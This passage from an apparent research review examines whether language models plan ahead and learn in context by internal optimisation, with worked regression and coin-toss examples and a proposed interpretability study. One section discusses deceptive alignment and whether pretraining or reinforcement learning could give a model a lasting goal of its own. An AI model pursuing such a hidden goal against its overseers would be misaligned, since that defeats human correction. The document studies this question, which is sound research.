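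Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plan ahead, starting with very short plans. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Removing features for the planned word made "an" less likely in those cases, and strengthening the features fivefold corrected many of the models' mistakes. On rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance. But they rarely planned far ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning on this task.

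*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It relies on steering, which means changing a model's activations to push it towards a particular output. Steering also brought out some planning when Hanna and Ameisen's models wrote prose. These results show that a model can use a target once it has one, but not that it forms such targets by itself.

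Next-token prediction would favour plans of this kind because the activations at the line break affect the predictions for every later word. Training can therefore improve those activations even if they only help with the last word of the line. Human poets also choose their words to lead up to a rhyme, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better. The plan may then be a prediction of what a poet would be aiming at, and it is no longer useful once the line ends. Although "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, nobody has shown that Claude did a full search by composing a line for each and comparing them.

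### Goals from pretraining and goals from later training

None of these experiments found a lasting goal of the model's own, and it is not clear why text prediction would create one. During pretraining, the model's predictions do not change the text that follows. Suppose a model preferred predictable text and gave a higher probability to a dull word so that the rest of the story would be easier to predict. The next sentence in the training data would stay the same, and the model would only lose accuracy on the current word. A goal about the consequences of its outputs therefore does not help a model during pretraining, unless the goal happens to improve its predictions in some other way.

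Deceptive alignment assumes that a model already has a lasting goal, so it cannot explain where that goal would come from. A model could in principle acquire one by accident, for instance if the mechanisms it uses to model people's goals came to control its outputs regardless of the text. But so far there is evidence only of goals that depend on the context.

Reinforcement learning changes the incentive. The model writes an output $y$, and training increases the expected reward:

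$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\big]$$

Training that rewards later outcomes can reinforce an early word or action for what it leads to. Developers commonly apply such training after pretraining, so a deployed agent that pursues a goal stubbornly may have acquired the goal at this stage, or it may be following its instructions or playing a character. Observers cannot tell from its behaviour which explanation is correct, much less conclude that predicting text gave it an objective.

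Kobayashi and colleagues showed experimentally how the two kinds of training can combine. After pretraining, they rewarded their system only when it completed a whole sequence of subgoals. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions failed because the pretrained network succeeded by chance only about once in a million attempts. A second network had discovered internal controllers without labels, and reinforcement learning that chose among these controllers reached a high success rate. The system learned its goal-directed skills by predicting other agents, and the reward determined which skills it used. Someone who observed only the finished system could easily attribute its persistence to pretraining.

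The same uncertainty affects the evidence from inside language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training as an assistant, and the main Qwen-3 results come from instruction-tuned models. Demircan and colleagues describe Llama as trained only to predict the next token, but they do not specify whether they used the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version. To trace a goal to text prediction, researchers would have to find it in a model before any of this later training.

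## Experiments that would tell internal optimisation from other in-context learning

To show that a language model learns from a prompt by internal optimisation, researchers would have to establish that it represents an objective, that it updates an internal state to reduce that objective, and that its outputs depend causally on that state. Nobody has yet shown all three in a model trained on text. Accurate answers do not establish any of them, because other methods can also produce accurate answers.

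### What counts as evidence

Researchers can test whether a network optimises an objective only if they name the objective before they look at the updates, since any series of updates can be written as gradient descent on a loss invented to fit it. A network represents an objective in a weak sense if its updates reduce the same loss on every prompt. The stronger sense requires a part that someone could change to make the network reduce a different loss. The small regression networks seem to lack such a part.

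The state, which could be fast weights or the remaining errors on the examples, should change from layer to layer in a direction that lowers the loss. A single gradient step from a fixed starting point barely meets this condition.

Behavioural tests alone may never show whether a model is optimising internally or learning in context some other way. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) compare systems that adapt their parameters to a context with systems that route each input among stored components. They prove that with squared loss, fixed features and a linear output, both are equivalent to kernel ridge regression on combined features of the input and the context. Behavioural tests can still rule out particular algorithms, and they take much less work than looking inside the network.

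### One prompt under rival algorithms

Take a prompt with two examples. The input (1, 0) has the label 1, the input (0, 2) has the label 4, and the query is (1, 1). Gradient descent starts from zero weights with a step size of 0.5 and reduces the average loss

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2}\Big[\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(2w_2-4)^2\Big]$$

At zero, the gradient is $(-0.5,-4)$, so one step gives the weights (0.25, 2) and the prediction 2.25. The second weight is then correct, but the first is 0.75 too low. The next step removes a quarter of that error, giving the weights (0.4375, 2) and the prediction 2.44. Least squares gives the weights (1, 2) and the prediction 3. The nearest example to the query is (1, 0), at a distance of 1, so a nearest-neighbour method copies its label and predicts 1.

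A model that only selects among tasks it has already learned might have learned two rules, "add the coordinates" and "add the coordinates and double the result". The doubling rule fits the examples better, with a total squared error of 1, compared with 4 for the other rule. If the model assumes little noise, it will select the doubling rule and predict 4.

The same two examples with other queries give:

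| Algorithm | Query (1, 1) | Query (1, 0) | Query (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 2.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Two gradient steps | 2.44 | 0.44 | 4 |
| Least squares | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Choice between the two known rules | 4 | 2 | 4 |

All five algorithms give the same answer to the last query. If a test contained nine prompts like that for every one with the query (1, 1), the mean squared difference between one gradient step and least squares would be only $0.75^2/10\approx0.06$. A network could then seem to match both. Rival algorithms also agree on most prompts in standard language tasks such as sorting film reviews, so high average agreement on these tasks is weak evidence of which method a network uses. A better test would use prompts on which the algorithms disagree and score each answer separately.

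Even an answer of 2.25 is not enough to identify one gradient step, because ridge regression with a penalty of about 0.76 gives the same answer. The two methods differ on the query (1, 0), where ridge regression with that penalty predicts 0.57 and the gradient step predicts 0.25. Researchers should therefore fit free constants, such as the step size and the penalty, on some prompts and keep them fixed on the rest.

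The predictions of some algorithms differ only after several steps. If iterative Newton and gradient descent both start from a prediction of 2.25, both predict 2.44 next. Newton's following two predictions are 2.68 and 2.90, while gradient descent's are 2.58 and 2.68. We therefore could not tell which of them a two-layer network was running.

A language model has to receive these numbers as text. Multiplying both labels by 100 would make the answers easy to tell apart, because the fitting and copying methods would then give about 225, 244, 300 and 100.

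### What the rival accounts predict

The table gives predictions for ideal versions of four methods.

| Test | Gradient descent | Closed-form or Newton-like fitting | Bayesian selection among known tasks | Pattern copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error by depth | Falls by a steady factor per layer | Falls at an increasing rate, or all at once | Falls when the task becomes clear, then levels off | Falls when matching is complete |
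| Error by number of examples | Falls, but too few steps leave a remainder | Near its minimum soon after the examples determine the weights | Falls quickly on known tasks | Falls slowly if inputs have many dimensions |
| Badly conditioned inputs | Large errors in directions where inputs vary little | Slightly more work | Little effect if the examples still identify the task | Matches depend mostly on the directions that vary most |
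| Unseen functions | Learns them if its features suit them | Learns them if its features suit them | Settles on the closest known task | Accurate only near an example |
| Reordered examples | No effect on full-batch steps, some effect on one step per example | No effect unless recent examples count more | No effect | No effect unless recent matches count more |
| Removal of induction heads | Harmful if they help pair inputs with labels | Harmful if they help pair inputs with labels | Little effect | Severe |
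| Removal of function-vector heads | Little effect unless they carry the fitted state | Little effect unless they carry the fitted state | Severe | Little effect |

The best way to tell whether a model fits a new function in context or selects one it learned in training is to test it on functions it has not seen. If it is fitting, badly conditioned inputs are the best way to distinguish plain gradient descent from a Newton-like method. Removing attention heads is less informative than it seems, because an optimiser may need the same copying step as an induction head, and function vectors could carry newly fitted parameters.

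Researchers can also test prompts longer than those used in training. A method that repeats the same update at every token should keep working, whereas one tied to particular positions should fail abruptly. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested this on a transformer with 2.7 million parameters, which had to track the hidden state of a random process. The model's uncertainty differed from the exact Bayesian value by an average of 0.000075 bits within the training length of 20 steps, 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. The paper calls the smooth increase strong evidence for a general recursive algorithm. This seems slightly generous, because the error at 50 steps, though still small, was nearly 400 times the error within the training length. The measure also compares only the uncertainty of the two predictions, so it can't identify the algorithm that produced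 them.

### Testing whether a model is Bayesian

Bayesian inference makes two predictions that researchers can test without knowing a model's prior. The first applies to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian model must give every ordering of the same data the same probability:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n)})$$

for any reordering $\sigma$. This property is exchangeability. It implies the martingale property, that the model should make the same prediction for the next observation as for a later one:

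$$p(z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

Suppose a Bayesian model starts with all biases of a coin equally likely and receives three heads and one tail. It gives the next toss a probability of $4/6=2/3$ of being heads. If it generates that toss itself and adds the result to its data, the probability becomes 5/7 after heads or 4/7 after tails. The average is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac23$$

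so invented data do not change its prediction on average. If a model's predictions drift as it generates more data, it is treating its own inventions as news.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for this drift in Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. They gave each model a series of observations and had it generate many continuations. They tested whether the average value changed along the continuations, and whether later changes correlated with earlier values. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian model.

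Given 50 coin tosses, most of the language models stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models left that range more often when they generated 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both violated it on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease in words.

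Falck and colleagues also estimated the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias from how much their continuations varied. A Bayesian model's uncertainty shrinks at a known rate as it sees more data. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but came closer to the Bayesian rate in Mistral and the larger GPT-3.

They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This holds for exact Bayesian inference, but the evidence against approximate inference is weaker. As they acknowledge, failures over long continuations can come from occasional lapses. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each toss will do so in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. They removed outliers to reduce this problem. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and some had been trained to follow instructions, which may have affected their ability to imitate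 random data.

The tests are even weaker evidence about internal optimisation. For example, a learner could keep one estimate of the probability of heads and move it a tenth of the way towards each new result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). This is gradient descent on squared error, with one step per toss. From an estimate of 0.6, the next estimate is 0.64 after heads and 0.54 after tails. The average is $0.6\cdot0.64+0.4\cdot0.54=0.6$, so the learner passes the martingale test. It fails exchangeability because, from 0.5, it reaches 0.495 after heads then tails, but 0.505 after tails then heads. A learner that only counts heads passes both tests once it has some data. We therefore cannot infer Bayesian selection from a pass or gradient descent from a failure.

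The martingale test also needs a model that can generate its own data. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) notes that the test therefore does not directly apply to transformers trained only to predict good actions, and introduces variants of these models that can generate the continuations.

### What sensitivity to order costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and measure how much worse this makes their predictions. Their measure is the number of extra bits a model needs to encode each observation, compared with a Bayesian predictor. With 256 coin tosses in the prompt, and after the team had mixed 1% random guessing into the predictions, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits per toss and Qwen2.5-14B needed 0.011. Both figures are small compared with the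 one bit it takes to encode a fair toss.

With few examples, the models' predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies, which give zero probability to anything that has not yet happened. But they were about as close to the predictions of a rule that adds one to every count before dividing. That rule is Bayesian inference with a uniform prior, so the result supports smoothed counting as much as anything more elaborate.

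Chlon and colleagues also traced much of the order sensitivity to the way Qwen encodes positions. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of about 21, but the predictions became slightly worse. Order effects may therefore depend more on the position encoding than on the learning algorithm. Training also affects order sensitivity. *Order Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the examples changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering logistic-regression examples barely changed the predictions of a transformer trained directly on Bayesian prediction tasks, although its architecture didn't enforce this.

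### The shape of the learning curve

If a model selects among known tasks by Bayes' rule, its accuracy should improve with the number of examples along a particular curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived this curve and compared it with others that make no assumption about Bayesian inference. In its simplest form, the probability of the correct next example after $n$ examples is

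$$p_n=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn}}$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the right task and $P_+$ is the probability it assigns to each correct example. The symbols $\rho_-$ and $P_-$ are the same quantities for the wrong tasks, and $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. With $\rho_+=0.1$, $P_+=0.9$, $P_-=0.3$ and $K=1$, the predicted probability of a correct example starts at 0.36 and rises to 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.84 over the first four examples.

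The team first trained small GPT-2-style models on synthetic text from five hidden sources, using the design of Xie and colleagues. They then tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on reasoning, personality and safety datasets. The table gives each curve's typical error as a fraction of the average probability. For the middle column, the team fitted the curves to the first 5% of the points and used them to predict the rest.

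| Curve | Small models, all points | Small models, predicted points | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |

The Bayesian curve predicted new points best for the small models. Its fitted priors were also roughly equal across the five sources, matching their proportions in the training data. This match is better evidence than a good fit, because the priors could easily have come out wrong. But these models had trained on a mixture of five tasks, so selection was their natural strategy. For the real language models, most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference.

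A closer fit would not have ruled out an optimiser, because a learner that chooses a stored task and one that fits a weight can both produce an S-shaped curve. In the numerical example, each new example triples the odds of the right task. If a temporary two-class classifier takes one gradient step on the summed cross-entropy of $n$ identical examples, each example adds the same amount to its score, so its odds also grow by a constant factor per example.

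### Why improving probes are weak evidence

If a network refines its answer from layer to layer, a probe for the correct answer will usually improve with depth, whatever method the network uses. Almost any account of in-context learning predicts this improvement, because training pushes the final layer towards the answer and earlier layers have to contribute something.

Probes for intermediate quantities, such as the fitted weights, are more specific, but different algorithms often compute closely related numbers. In the two-example prompt, summing each input times its label gives (1, 8), while least squares gives (1, 2). If the inputs are instead at right angles and have length one, both methods give the same result. A probe trained mostly on such prompts could recover the least-squares weights from a network that had computed only the sum.

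Even a near-perfect probe result is weak evidence of internal optimisation. Chlon and colleagues used probes to recover the number of heads and the length of a coin-toss sequence from Qwen and Llama models almost exactly ($R^2=0.9998$). To test whether Qwen used this information, they took the part of its activations that carried it in one prompt and inserted that part into another. At layer 24, this restored 88% of the difference between the two prompts' answers, while random replacements of the same size had almost no effect. Qwen's predictions therefore depend on these counts, but keeping counts requires no optimisation.

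### Editing the fast weights

Researchers could use the same kind of intervention to test for internal optimisation by editing the inferred fast (temporary) weights. Suppose a network has taken one gradient step on the two-example prompt, so these weights are (0.25, 2). Changing the first weight to 2 should raise its answer to the query (1, 1) from 2.25 to 4 and its answer to (1, 0) from 0.25 to 2. Its answer to (0, 2) should stay at 4.

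The same edit has to produce all three results. This condition is hard to meet because the weight changes that Dherin and colleagues derived generally differ from query to query.

The next layer allows a stricter test. With a first weight of 2, the prediction for the example (1, 0) is 2, but the label is 1. Another gradient step of the same size should therefore lower the weight to 1.75, and an exact Newton step would lower it to 1. A network that looked up a known task or copied a label would not be expected to correct the edit by either amount. Such a correction would be direct evidence that the network updates its state to reduce an error.

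But to edit the state, researchers need to know where it is. The regression networks of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues store the remaining errors instead of weights, so an edit would have to change those errors and the current prediction for the query together.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, provide a useful template for such experiments. They trained small transformers to predict sequences produced by two simple automata that respond to each other. The best prediction requires a belief about the hidden state of each automaton, and linear probes recovered both beliefs almost perfectly. They then replaced one belief with the corresponding belief from a different sequence. The predictions changed almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, closing about 98% of the gap between no effect and a perfect edit. Blends of the old and new beliefs produced intermediate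 predictions, which suggests the network had learned a general relation between beliefs and predictions.

This is impressive evidence for a causal state, but not for an objective that the network minimises. Ehrlich and colleagues also found that they could not steer their networks effectively on some other processes, so such an edit can fail even in a small model with a known correct answer.

Interventions can also mislead. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites arguments that inserting activations can overstate a component's role and that removing a component can understate its role. For instance, another head may compensate for one that researchers remove. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that the results depend on how researchers alter the prompt and which output they measure, and that an important activation may carry the result of a computation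 done elsewhere. Random edits of the same size and edits to several different layers are therefore essential controls.

### Editing the objective

Changing the fast weights tests the state but not whether the network represents its loss. To test that, researchers would have to change how the network measures fit. Suppose the same input appears three times, with the labels 2, 3 and 10. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 5, while absolute error is lowest at the median, 3. If an edit to one internal variable switched the network from squared to absolute error, its answer for that input should move from 5 to 3. The same edit should make the network less sensitive to outliers across other prompts, but have no effect when one rule fits all the examples perfectly.

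A prompt might produce the same switch, for example by stating that some of the labels are typing errors. Researchers could then look for the internal variable that the instruction changes, and set it to the same value while the model processes a prompt without the instruction. If this reproduced the switch, it would show that a language model has an adjustable criterion that its internal process serves. That would be far more relevant to safety than further evidence that models perform well at regression. A negative result would be compatible with a fixed least-squares formula.

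### A feasible study

OLMo3, the open model that Wen and colleagues tested, would suit such a study because its training text and intermediate checkpoints are public. The 7-billion-parameter version is small enough for detailed interventions. Researchers should use checkpoints from before any instruction training.

The tasks could become more like language in four stages:

- **Numbers.** The model predicts labels for pairs of numbers, in prompts where the rival algorithms disagree.
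- **Invented words.** Each prompt gives the total prices of baskets of imaginary goods, such as two daxes and a blicket, and asks for the price of a new basket. This is still linear regression, but in words.
- **Real sentences.** Each sentence gets a score that combines two familiar qualities, such as politeness and optimism, with randomly chosen weights.
- **Continuous prose.** A story mentions a character's ratings of several meals in passing, without marking inputs or labels, and the model predicts the next rating.

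A search of the training text could confirm that the invented words and their prices are new. Each stage should also include some familiar rules for comparison, such as equal prices for all goods. At each stage, researchers would fit the constants of every candidate algorithm on half of the prompts and compare predictions on the other half. The candidates should include averages weighted by similarity, since these can resemble a fitted function when examples lie close together. Researchers should make these comparisons before they search for an internal state, edit it and check whether later layers correct the edit.

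The tests also need control networks whose methods are already known. One would be a small transformer built to take gradient steps. Another would be trained on too few tasks to learn a general method, so that it selects among the tasks it has stored. Copies of OLMo3 with random weights would show which results come from the architecture alone. If the tests misidentified any of these networks, the results on the trained model would mean little.

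Comparing training checkpoints would show whether the ability to learn new rules appears together with induction heads, function-vector heads or an editable state. If the ability appeared well before the state, the state could not explain it. Each measurement should cover several neighbouring checkpoints, because OLMo3's behaviour on some prompts varied widely from one checkpoint to the next.

The optimisation view would be hard to defend if the model learned new rules at every stage but its answers followed similarity-weighted averages, or if no edit to its state carried over from one query to another. If the model answered accurately far from any example, for rules with random weights, that would count strongly against the view that it selects among stored tasks. So would a state that researchers could set to any value, including weights that match no familiar rule. The view that results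 on simple tasks do not carry over would be much weaker if the same editable, self-correcting state appeared in the sentence and story tasks. If the state appeared only with numbers, that would support this view, provided the same methods could still find an optimiser built into a network that processes prose.
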